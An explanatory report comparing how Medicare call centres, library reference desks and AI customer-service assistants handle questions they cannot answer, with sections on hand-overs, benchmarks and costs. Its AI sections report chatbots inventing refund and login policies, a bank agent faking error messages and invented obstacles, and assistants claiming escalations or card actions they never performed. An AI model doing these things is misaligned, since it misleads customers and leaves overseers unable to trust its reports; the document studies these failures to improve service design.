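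GAO also gave credit for referrals in its own test. If an agent pointed to a document instead of explaining the rule, the callers looked for it and marked the response correct and complete only if the document contained everything a doctor would need to bill properly.

Medicare's standard doesn't fit the call-centre explanation well. Officially, these agents could earn full marks for accuracy by passing a question to the right place, yet they gave wrong answers to more than half of the test questions. Either they didn't realise they were wrong, or other pressures mattered more than their accuracy score.

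Agents may also have noticed that wrong answers about policy rarely affected their scores. The agency told GAO that knowledge scores were close to 100 percent, which it said was unsurprising because about 95 percent of calls concerned simpler matters. Most centres also took calls from patients, and had to review only one call from a doctor's office per agent per month. At that rate, a reviewer would hear each agent answer a policy question about once every 20 months.

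The agency later required five reviewed calls per agent per month. If one call in 20 is about policy, an agent's monthly sample still has only about a 23 percent chance of including at least one policy call. A general sample of calls is therefore a poor test of how well a service handles its hardest questions.

Checking the answers also takes specialist knowledge. The agency's own staff began listening in on calls in 2003, starting with ten per centre each month, but found this overwhelming and cut the number to five. Officials also admitted to GAO that these staff did not know enough to tell whether the agents' answers were correct.

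CMS checked the new specialists more closely, reviewing all of their work in the 2005 budget year, including whether each referral had been appropriate. Such a review can reveal needless escalation, when an agent refers a question she could have answered, but not missed escalation, when she answers a question herself and gets it wrong, because that question never reaches a specialist. A service that reviews only referrals could therefore conclude that its agents refer too many questions without noticing that they also bluff on others.

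### Keeping track of the question

Under the current CMS rules, a question that moves between the two levels of agents counts only once and stays open until someone resolves it. If it goes to the specialists, the centre closes it as a phone call and reopens it as a written question, which the specialists must take responsibility for answering.

The rules are looser when a call centre passes a question on. The centre can close a promised callback once it has told the caller that another department of the same contractor has the question, and it can close a letter by transferring it to another department. In both cases, the centre can meet its deadline before anyone has found the answer.

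The average wait for an agent must be no more than 60 seconds, but this excludes time spent waiting for a transfer to a second agent. A centre could meet the standard by answering quickly and then leaving callers in another queue. These weaknesses in the measures don't show that Medicare's contractors exploit them.

The rules also limit callbacks to 10 percent of the questions that agents handle by phone. The limit discourages agents from putting off easy questions, but it can also encourage guessing when many questions are hard. If 15 percent of a centre's questions need research, for example, its agents can offer callbacks on only two-thirds of them. They must transfer, refer or immediately answer the rest, and guessing becomes more tempting if the specialists are also busy.

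A better measure would track each question until it is resolved. Alibaba's count of repeat contacts does something similar. But a caller who received a convincing wrong answer may not come back within three days, so a service would also need to check a sample of the final answers.

### Transferring the caller or consulting an expert

In a tiered service, the first agent can transfer the caller to someone more skilled, keep the call and ask for advice, or take down the question and have an expert call back. Medicare's public help line, 1-800-MEDICARE, used both transfers and expert callbacks when GAO examined it in 2008.

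About 2,600 agents worked in two tiers and handled 15.9 million calls between September 2007 and July 2008. The first tier took 95 percent of the calls. More complex requests, such as enrolling in a private Medicare plan, went to the second. Agents in either tier could refer particularly hard questions, about 1 percent of all calls, to a reference centre. They sent the details there instead of transferring the caller, and the centre's staff researched the question and contacted the caller.

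Callers generally waited longer for the second tier. In September 2007 the average wait was about 12 minutes, compared with seven and a half for the first tier. The gap soon narrowed to less than a minute, and for two months the second-tier wait was slightly shorter. But a caller who started with a first-tier agent might have to wait in both queues and then explain the problem again.

The contract allowed agents to transfer no more than 20 percent of calls, and part of the contractor's fee depended on staying within that limit. Officials told GAO that a higher rate might mean agents were transferring callers inappropriately. The monthly rate ranged from about 13 to almost 20 percent, so the contractor always met the standard. This doesn't show that agents transferred the right calls, because the rate could be the same even if half the transfers were needless and many hard questions stayed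 with the wrong agent.

Some of the line's measures could also discourage useful delays. In November 2007 the contractor called more people back within 48 hours instead of keeping them on hold. The agency counted these callbacks as unhandled calls, so the contractor exceeded its limit and needed a waiver. The callbacks were meant to shorten the queue, but an agent who needed time to research an answer would face a similar problem if her employer counted every unfinished call as a failure.

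If an agent asks an expert for advice rather than transferring the call, the caller avoids a second queue. The current CMS rules for the doctors' lines let second-level agents advise first-level ones without speaking to the caller. Thistle's agents could likewise use a coloured card to call on a supervisor. The caller explains the problem once, and the agent hears the answer and may remember it next time.

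But this arrangement occupies two workers at once, and the expert depends on the first agent's account of the problem. If the agent has misunderstood the question, the expert may correctly answer a different one. GAO did not compare transfers with consultation or test the accuracy of answers in 2008, so its report can't show which method leaves callers better informed.

A referral is also useless if no one is there to take it. Some of GAO's test calls to 1-800-MEDICARE ended at closed offices, and GAO later recorded that the agency running the line had changed its routing to prevent this. The reform was small, but it addressed a type of failure that agents could not have prevented by being honest.

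By 2006, the help line's contractors were also reviewing monthly data on the topics agents most often sought help with, and covering those topics in training. Managers can learn what staff don't know from such requests, but they miss the gap when an agent bluffs instead, at least until somebody checks the answer.

### A library that relied on referral

In 1986 the main library at Brigham Young University in Utah replaced the professional subject specialists at its reference desks with student assistants, supported by one full-time assistant in each of five departments. The library expected the students to answer most questions and refer the rest to the specialists.

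Christensen, Benson and colleagues tested the arrangement in early 1987 for *An Evaluation of Reference Desk Service*. Fifteen library employees posed as users, and each asked one question at each of the five desks.

| What the user received | Questions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A correct and complete answer | 24 | 32% |
| An appropriate referral | 3 | 4% |
| A correct but incomplete answer | 19 | 25% |
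| A wrong answer | 12 | 16% |
| No suitable answer | 17 | 23% |

The library's headline figure of 36 percent correct combines the first two rows. Unlike Medicare's standard, it includes only appropriate referrals. The students also referred 11 of the 17 questions for which they had no suitable answer, but these referrals evidently did not count as successes.

That left six questions that the students neither answered nor referred, compared with 31 that they answered incompletely or wrongly. Christensen and colleagues think the students tended to stop once they had found some information, and often knew too little about the subject to judge whether it was right. Permission to say "I don't know" would have done little to help a student who thought she had found the answer.

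The students did worst when they didn't look anything up. They answered 14 questions without consulting a source, and none of the answers was both correct and complete. Four were wrong and three were incomplete. Some of these may have been bluffs, but a student could also have sincerely believed she remembered the answer.

More than half the students said that specialists weren't available when they needed to refer a question. Yet referrals were clearly not overloading the specialists, who estimated that they received fewer than two an hour, and fewer than one when they were officially on call. Christensen and colleagues could not tell whether the students rarely referred questions because the specialists were hard to reach or because the students didn't see the need.

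The full-time assistants, who supervised the students, also rated the students' ability to refer questions more highly than the specialists did, giving it 4 out of 5 rather than 3. Managers who rely on supervisors' impressions could therefore miss the problem.

The referral system doesn't fully explain the low score. The library had no comparable test from before the reorganisation, and 61 percent of the answers were at least partly correct. Still, the study is good evidence that telling staff to refer hard questions can fail because they don't recognise which questions are hard.

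Professional librarians can also stop too early. In Hernon and McClure's test of government-document libraries, summarised by Tewell, librarians spent an average of three to five minutes on a question, regardless of what it was. They found 89 percent of their correct answers within five minutes. Hernon and McClure took this as evidence that librarians follow a "five-minute answer rule". Easy questions are quicker to answer, so the 89 percent figure doesn't prove that more time would have helped. But the findings suggest that removing a call centre's handle-time targets might not by itself make staff search for longer.

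### Training librarians in Maryland

Maryland's public libraries have the clearest record of improvement, although their programme aimed mainly to improve answers rather than referrals. It grew out of the state library agency's 1983 survey of 60 branches, which found that staff answered 55 percent of questions correctly and also recorded how librarians behaved. Ralph Gers and Lillie Seward reported the results in 1985, and Seward, by then Lillie Dyson, described what followed in a later talk.

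*Improving Quality of Documents Reference Service* (Dyson, 1999) reports that accuracy was connected with several habits of conversation, but not with the size of the reference collection, the number of staff or how busy they were. *Peer Coaching in a University Reference Department* (Arthur) lists these habits as asking open questions, restating the request, showing interest, seeming comfortable with the question, and following up.

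The agency turned these habits into a three-day workshop and trained more than 200 staff from 14 library systems. Participants took turns playing the librarian, the user and an observer, using questions real users had asked. Afterwards, colleagues watched each other at work and gave feedback, which Dyson calls the cornerstone of the training.

A second survey at the same 60 branches found that trained librarians answered more than 77 percent of questions correctly, while untrained ones answered 60 percent. By 1994, after two more surveys, the lowest-scoring library system did better than the highest-scoring one had in 1983.

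Dyson credits the training with the difference between the two groups. Including an untrained group makes this claim much stronger than a before-and-after comparison alone would. Accuracy among untrained staff was five points above the original average, so if both groups started at the same level, training could explain about 17 points of the 22-point rise. But Dyson does not report that the agency chose trainees at random, and libraries that sent staff to a workshop may have been keener to improve anyway. The best performers also had supervisors who encouraged the new habits, some of whom wrote them into job descriptions.

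Most of the improvement must have come from questions that had previously received partial answers, directions to a source, referrals or no answer at all. Only 6 percent of responses in the first survey were wrong answers, so even if less bluffing had eliminated all of them, it would account for just over a quarter of the rise.

Following up may still help to catch errors. When a librarian asks whether she has fully answered the question, the user can tell her if she misunderstood it. This catches misunderstandings better than factual errors. The shopper with the headphones would notice if an agent explained how to exchange them when she wanted a refund, but not if he told her the wrong deadline.

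The coaching also separated help from evaluation, which most call centres combine. Arthur notes that staff may hesitate to practise new skills in front of a supervisor who also judges their performance. When Temple University's library in Philadelphia tried peer coaching in 1989, staff chose their own coaches and agreed on what the coaches would watch for. A worker might find it easier to admit ignorance to a coach she had chosen than to the person who decides her bonus. Staff at Temple said the coaching made them more aware of how they dealt with users, but the library did not measure accuracy or how often staff admitted ignorance.

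### Separating the effects

Three features recur in these services. Someone has time to research hard questions, that person or team is responsible for replying, and managers use the questions staff couldn't answer to improve training. Medicare adopted all three, but there is no published test of accuracy afterwards. Maryland measured accuracy, but changed librarians' training, coaching and supervision at about the same time. None of these studies isolates the effect of any one feature.

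A call centre could test the effects of rewarding referrals and providing expert help by randomly assigning agents to four groups. One group would receive full marks for an appropriate referral, another would have an expert available during calls, a third would have both, and the fourth would continue as before. All would have the same training and reference materials. Test callers would ask difficult questions and record the first reply, the final answer and how long the final answer took.

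If agents bluff because admitting ignorance lowers their score, giving them full marks for referrals should lead them to refer many of the questions they now answer wrongly, even without an expert on call. If they don't notice their mistakes, as often seems to have happened with the students at Brigham Young, neither the marks nor the expert would help much, because the agents wouldn't think to ask. The centre would then do better to have someone check answers before callers act on them.

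## AI service assistants with and without an honest way out

Customers who get replies directly from an AI assistant can act on a wrong answer before anyone at the company sees it. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its reply, people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt booked two flights at full price and applied within a week. The airline refused because it did not allow retroactive applications.

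In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages, for the chatbot's false answer. Air Canada had argued that it couldn't be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked. It may have been a language model that made up the rule, or an older kind of chatbot that returned a reply an employee had written badly or forgotten to update. The second case would be closer to the sincere error of a worker who trusts an outdated policy page. The reply also linked to a page with the correct rule.

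Moffatt phoned Air Canada on the day of the first booking, but the call didn't correct the mistake. An employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal found no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could apply for it retroactively.

### The Cursor support bot

The second case is more clearly a fabrication. In April 2025 Cursor, an AI coding assistant, began logging users out when they switched devices. Users who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam" that described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. According to eWeek, the email called a limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature". Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that Sam was a bot and that the policy didn't exist.

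Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and said it was investigating. He later explained, according to Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, that Cursor used AI-assisted replies as the "first filter" for support email. The logouts appear to have come from a bug that affected slow connections.

The company was still looking for the cause after the emails went out, so the bot could hardly have found it on a reference page. An honest bot would have said the cause was unknown and passed the report to an engineer. Customers who believed Sam was human also had no reason to ask for a person. Cursor has since labelled its AI replies to support emails.

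Neither the tribunal's decision nor these reports identify the model or its training data. The two cases show how a false policy can harm a company and its customers, but they are not evidence that either system learned from call-centre transcripts.

### When instructions rule out honest answers

A company's instructions can lead to fabrication whatever the model was trained on. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, a J.P. Morgan AI Research study of a simulated bank agent, began with an accident in testing. A user warned the agent, which ran on GPT-4o, that its connection would fail unless it gave out some information. The agent responded with fake error messages, as if it had crashed, then carried on normally when the user offered a verification code.

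In the controlled experiments in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, a second model played an increasingly frustrated customer who wanted something the agent was not allowed to provide. At first the agent had several ways out. It could suggest another department, drop its role and admit to being an AI, or reveal information it already held. The researchers recorded no invented obstacles in 360 turns under these conditions.

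Some of these ways out were honest but undesirable. The agent leaked information 62 times and dropped its assigned role 26 times. An assistant can therefore avoid fabrication and still fail the bank, which also wants it to protect customers' data.

The researchers then tightened the instructions to remove most or all of the ways out, and ran eight longer sessions of 60 turns each.

| Restrictions | Sessions with invented obstacles | Turns with invented obstacles |
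|---|---|---|
| Most ways out removed | 3 of 4 | 14 of 240 |
| All ways out removed | 3 of 4 | 71 of 240 |

In one reply, the agent blamed a delay on slow data transfer to a "billing module", but its instructions described only a customer-records screen that was still loading.

Eight sessions is a small sample, and the results ranged from no invented obstacles in two sessions to 30 in another. GPT-4o is also an old model. No session had a fabrication before turn 11, by which time many real customers would have left.

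Earlier changes to the instructions had also permitted plausible-sounding explanations. But the agent invented nothing in the first 360 turns, even though that permission was in place for some of them. The loss of honest options is therefore a more likely cause than the permission alone, although the researchers changed several things together.

The count of zero also depends on what qualifies as an invented obstacle. At an intermediate stage, the agent cited "audit restrictions" that were not in its instructions, but the researchers recorded no fabrication in the 60 turns from that stage.

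Among experiments on AI assistants, this one most resembles a call centre that leaves staff with no honest answer to give. But the agent's false statements were excuses for not helping, caused by conflicting instructions. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether an assistant will make up a refund rule when it simply doesn't know the real one.

The agent's manner seems to have mattered too. The researchers tried five roles in the bank, and when they removed most of the ways out, only the compliance officer invented nothing. They credit its formal style, which made replies such as "I am not authorised to comment" sound natural. The same reply would sound out of character from an assistant required to be chatty and always helpful.

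The researchers also gave the agent the customer's true balance partway through a conversation. When the agent had not yet fabricated anything, it passed the figure on to the customer. After one doubtful statement, it acknowledged the figure but still mentioned system problems. In the four tests where it had already fabricated at least twice, it ignored the figure. Each of the six tests ran only once, but if the pattern holds, correcting an assistant late in a conversation may not work, and a human would need to take over.

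### Compensation before the facts

An assistant can also settle a case before it understands what happened. Ng, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* with 2,500 complaint scenarios based on public exchanges between customers and companies. Seven models each played the service agent, and a model playing the customer revealed the story gradually, as real customers often do.

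The agents could offer refunds, compensation for losses, and up to $200 in goodwill vouchers or credit. For three of the models, the researchers recorded when the agent first made a goodwill offer and how many of the relevant facts the customer had revealed by then.

| Model | Offered goodwill in its first reply | Offered it by its second reply | Average share of facts revealed when it made the offer |
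|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 31% | 79% | 26% |
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 80% | 21% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92% | 97% | 19% |

An early offer, like a bluff, can end a conversation before anyone has established the facts. But it is a real offer, not a false statement, and a company might reasonably prefer paying $30 to investigating a minor complaint. The study doesn't measure fabrication.

Ng and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on 5,125 example replies and 1,018 preference pairs. This raised its average score for handling complaints from 2.95 to 3.58 out of five and lowered its average offer from $86 to $45. Written procedures also raised GPT-5's score from 3.45 to 3.92.

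GPT-5 assigned these scores, and its ratings broadly agreed with those of human raters. Ng and colleagues had no human agents handle the same complaints, so the study can't show whether people would have waited longer to offer compensation.

The simulation also had no back-end systems, yet the agents often claimed to have used such systems. In one sample conversation, a 71-year-old wheelchair user complained about a driver's conduct, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro replied it had "formally escalated" the matter to two teams. In another, GPT-5 said it had opened an investigation into a vanished hotel booking. It promised to explain the cause within two business days, then spent several more turns asking for details.

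Such claims may be acceptable in a role play, where the agent stands in for an employee who could do these things. They would be false coming from a live chatbot with no connection to those teams, such as the one Tian Pan described, which promised customers a reply from a queue it couldn't reach. Ng and colleagues did not count how often the agents made these claims.

### How benchmarks score a transfer

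Most tests of service assistants include an option to transfer the customer. In tau-bench, a widely used family of benchmarks, a model plays a customer with a goal, and the assistant must follow a company's policy while using tools to look up or change records. The tasks include changing flights, modifying shop orders and, in later versions, fixing mobile phones.

Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026) explain in *VAmoS Bench* that the original tau-bench scores an attempt on the final state of the company's database and the agent's messages to the customer. An assistant that transfers the customer needlessly will therefore usually fail if the database should have changed. If the assistant should have refused the request, the database should stay the same, so it might still pass.

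*CUEing User Simulators* (2026) treats a transfer as an error if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself, or if repeated transfers trap the customer. In its retail example, a shopper wants a price difference refunded as a gift card. The agent can explain that the exchange has already gone through and can't be changed, so transferring the shopper to a human wouldn't help.

Customer pressure can also trigger a transfer. In an example from *XYEval* (2026), an angry passenger demands either full compensation for a completed flight or a supervisor. The agent knows the policy but gives in and transfers the call. The researchers call this transfer unhelpful, and it uses up a worker's time. But the passenger got to speak to a person, as they had asked, and the agent said nothing false. For the passenger, a refusal to transfer might have been worse.

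These benchmarks don't clearly show how often current models transfer customers too early, too late or for no good reason. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations* (2026) counted one premature transfer among an ordinary agent's failures on a small set of phone-repair tasks. *XYEval* found that three models' scores on a tau-bench successor fell by 26 to 37 percent when users gave bad advice, but that drop includes every kind of failure, not just bad transfers. A general warning in the models' instructions reduced the drop to between 7 and 20 percent.

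The overall scores also have problems. According to *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, tau-bench still contains tasks that are impossible to solve or have no single right answer, and its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a hand-over. The grading instructions in *SCOPE* (2026) accept a live transfer, a support ticket for a human specialist, a promise that a person will get in touch, or a direct link to a human in live chat. They don't accept a phone number or a general help page. A second check covers whether the hand-over was warranted, so an assistant can fail by escalating needlessly as well as by not escalating.

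This distinction is sensible because a customer given a phone number has to join the back of another queue. But the grader judges whether a hand-over took place from the text of the reply, so it could count an assistant's false claim to have opened a ticket as an escalation.

A simulated transfer also has nobody at the other end. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test for voice assistants, tells its simulated callers to end the call once a transfer starts rather than try to speak to the live agent. It tells some callers to decline a transfer, so the assistant must try something else. In either case, the test can't show whether a human would have answered or known why the customer was calling.

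### Who pays for a wrong answer

How willing an assistant should be to hand over depends on the costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) considers a model that either acts on its own judgement, at a cost if it is wrong, or escalates to a person, at the cost of that person's time. This is the threshold formula for guessing, with costs in place of scores. If p is the chance that the model is right, acting is cheaper on average when

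p > 1 − (cost of escalating / cost of an error)

If a chat with a human agent costs an airline $5 and a wrong answer costs it $812, as in Moffatt's case, the chatbot should answer only when it is more than 99.4 percent likely to be right.

But few misled customers are likely to take a company to a tribunal. If one in a hundred did, and the others cost the airline nothing, a wrong answer would cost it $8.12 on average and the threshold would fall to 38 percent. If fewer than about one in 160 did, answering would always be cheaper for the airline than handing over, however poor the guess. Each misled passenger would lose the same amount in all three cases.

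Rulings such as Moffatt's move some of that loss back to the company. Bad publicity can do the same, and some of Cursor's users reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. A company that counts its customers' losses as its own would set a high threshold even without such rulings or bad publicity.

Call centres also measure *containment*, which Meyer and colleagues define as the share of calls that an automated system resolves without handing off to a human. They add that some calls should end in a refusal or a redirection. If a manager checks only whether a human got involved, an invented answer that satisfies the caller raises containment, and a necessary hand-over lowers it.

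The way a company pays for its assistant can add to this pressure. Some suppliers charge for each case the assistant resolves. If a supplier earned $1 when a customer left satisfied and nothing when the assistant handed the customer over, a convincing wrong answer would earn as much as a right one. W would then be greater than A in the formula for satisfaction scores, so any guess would pay better than a hand-over.

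Cancelling the fee when a customer returns with the same problem would help, but even if every wrong answer lost its fee, it would still earn the supplier at least as much as a hand-over. To favour hand-overs, the contract would have to penalise wrong answers or pay for appropriate hand-overs. The fee motivates the supplier rather than the model, so it would make an assistant bluff more only if the supplier trained or instructed it to avoid hand-overs.

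The law can also give people a way past an automated system. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, entitles people to human intervention in certain fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of an online loan application. Because that right concerns decisions about a person, it would probably not help a shopper who wanted someone to check a chatbot's description of a refund rule.

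### Deciding when to hand over

Developers can leave the decision to hand a conversation to a person to the model or to ordinary software. The customer-service system in *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) uses both. The model can recommend a handoff based on the conversation, but the software makes the decision by applying fixed rules to a running record of requests for a human and attempts to clarify the problem. The record resets when the subject changes.

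Such rules are predictable and make it harder for a single angry message to force a transfer. But a customer who asks only once for a person may not get one, which could be frustrating if they already know the assistant can't help.

The same system gives the model less room to invent answers by having it choose an entry from a list of frequently asked questions, which supplies the text of the reply. In one test, an automatic ranking put the right entry first about 57 percent of the time, while a language model that read the candidates chose the right one about 81 percent of the time. An assistant built this way would rarely make up a refund rule, but it could still send a shopper the true answer to a different question, as some agents at 1-800-MEDICARE did when they picked the wrong script.

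Training can improve a model's judgement about when to escalate. *Act or Escalate?* found that overconfident models acted when they should have escalated, while underconfident ones escalated decisions they could have handled. The most effective remedy was imitation training on worked examples of reasoning about uncertainty and consequences. A model trained this way made nearly the best possible choices, even on subjects it hadn't been trained on. The tests covered automated decisions in general, so a service assistant might do less well with an impatient customer.

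*Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) describes an assistant designed from the start to question customers and route their cases to the right place. More than 90 percent of its hand-overs were appropriate (*precision*), and more than 90 percent of the customers who needed a hand-over got one (*recall*).

If 100 out of 1,000 customers needed a person, 90 percent on both measures would mean that 90 of them reached one, ten did not, and ten others were sent to one needlessly. Whether ten missed cases are acceptable depends on the business. They would matter far more for customers in distress than for shoppers with opened headphones.

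### Hand-overs at Alibaba

The best evidence from real customers comes from an experiment Alibaba ran on Taobao in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) covers 647 service workers and about 681,000 chats. Alibaba randomly chose 302 of the workers to supervise an AI agent that handled some standard problems by itself. Each of the AI's chats had a designated worker who could watch it and take over.

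Only 5.8 percent of chats were simple enough to be eligible for the AI. Even so, a person took over in 65 percent of the 11,069 chats the AI began. Software triggered most of these hand-overs, either because the problem was beyond the AI's abilities or because the customer seemed frustrated or doubtful. In the rest, the supervising worker stepped in before the software did.

Wang and colleagues matched each of the AI's chats with a similar one that a human had handled throughout. "No clear change" in the table means the difference was not statistically significant.

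| What happened in the AI's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back within seven days | Rating out of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software handed over a problem the AI couldn't solve | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software handed over a frustrated or doubtful customer | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| The worker chose to take over | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
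| Nobody took over | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

When the AI reached the limit of its abilities and a person took over, the chat took longer, but customers were about as satisfied as if they had dealt with a human throughout. This suggests that customers don't necessarily punish a service when its AI assistant hands over what it can't do.

Hand-overs that came after customers had become frustrated went much worse. They tended to happen later in the chat, and the workers who took over replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and did less to find information or offer solutions. The same workers did better when they stepped in early. Wang and colleagues suggest that workers thought it was too late to fix the chats with frustrated customers.

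The timing may not explain all of the difference. Alibaba assigned workers at random, but the type of hand-over depended on how each chat went. Matching on the details of the chat, customer and worker can't fully account for anger that grew during the conversation, and some of these customers might have given low ratings to anyone.

Customers rated chats that the AI finished alone far lower than human chats, but they were no more likely to return with the same problem. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked the AI's way of communicating, not its solutions. A manager who looked only at ratings would therefore underestimate the AI, but looking only at containment (the share of chats the AI finishes without a human) would encourage more of the chats that customers rated so low.

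Ratings and repeat contacts don't measure whether the answers were true, so the experiment can't show how often the AI fabricated answers or whether handing over reduced fabrication.

Workers who supervised the AI also got slightly higher ratings, by 0.09 points, on the harder problems they handled without it, apparently because they switched between chats less often. An assistant that takes over routine work can therefore give staff more time for the questions it can't answer, provided the company doesn't use the savings to cut those staff.

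### What an honest hand-over requires

An honest way out first requires a real recipient for the customer's question. At Alibaba, this was a specific worker who was already responsible for the chat. A team or a queue also works if somebody checks it and has to reply. Giving a published phone number is honest as long as the assistant presents it as only that, but the customer still has to find the answer.

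The recipient also needs to know what has already happened. Taobao's workers took over within the same chat, so they could read the customer's messages. That record should include what the assistant said, because the customer may have acted on it. If an assistant has promised the shopper a full refund on her opened headphones, the returns team needs to know before it offers store credit.

Finally, the assistant must not claim to have done something that it hasn't. Meyer and colleagues looked for such claims in 3,300 simulated phone calls to a bank's card service, in which 11 voice assistants could look up, freeze, cancel and replace cards. They compared what each assistant told the caller with the record of what it did, and found at least 27 mismatches, involving ten of the 11 assistants. One assistant told a caller that it had cancelled a pending replacement and ordered a new card, but the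 record contained no cancellation.

In 14 of the 27 cases, nothing in the record supported the assistant's claim. In four, the claim contradicted a result the assistant had just received, and in the other nine, the assistant announced something too early or misdescribed the current state of the account.

These mismatches made up only about 2 percent of the failures in the test. The true number could be higher, because the researchers counted only those stated explicitly in the automated grader's explanations. The researchers work for the company that runs the testing platform, and no human checked a sample of the grader's verdicts. The callers were simulated, and many of the assistants used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that was already old by the time of the test in July 2026.

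A developer can prevent many false claims by having ordinary software write the confirmation only after the receiving system has accepted the case. A shopper might then read, "I don't know whether opened sale goods qualify for a refund. Your question is now with the returns team, who will email you by Thursday." The model could write the first sentence. The software should add the second only once the question is in the team's queue, and Thursday should be a deadline the team has agreed to meet.
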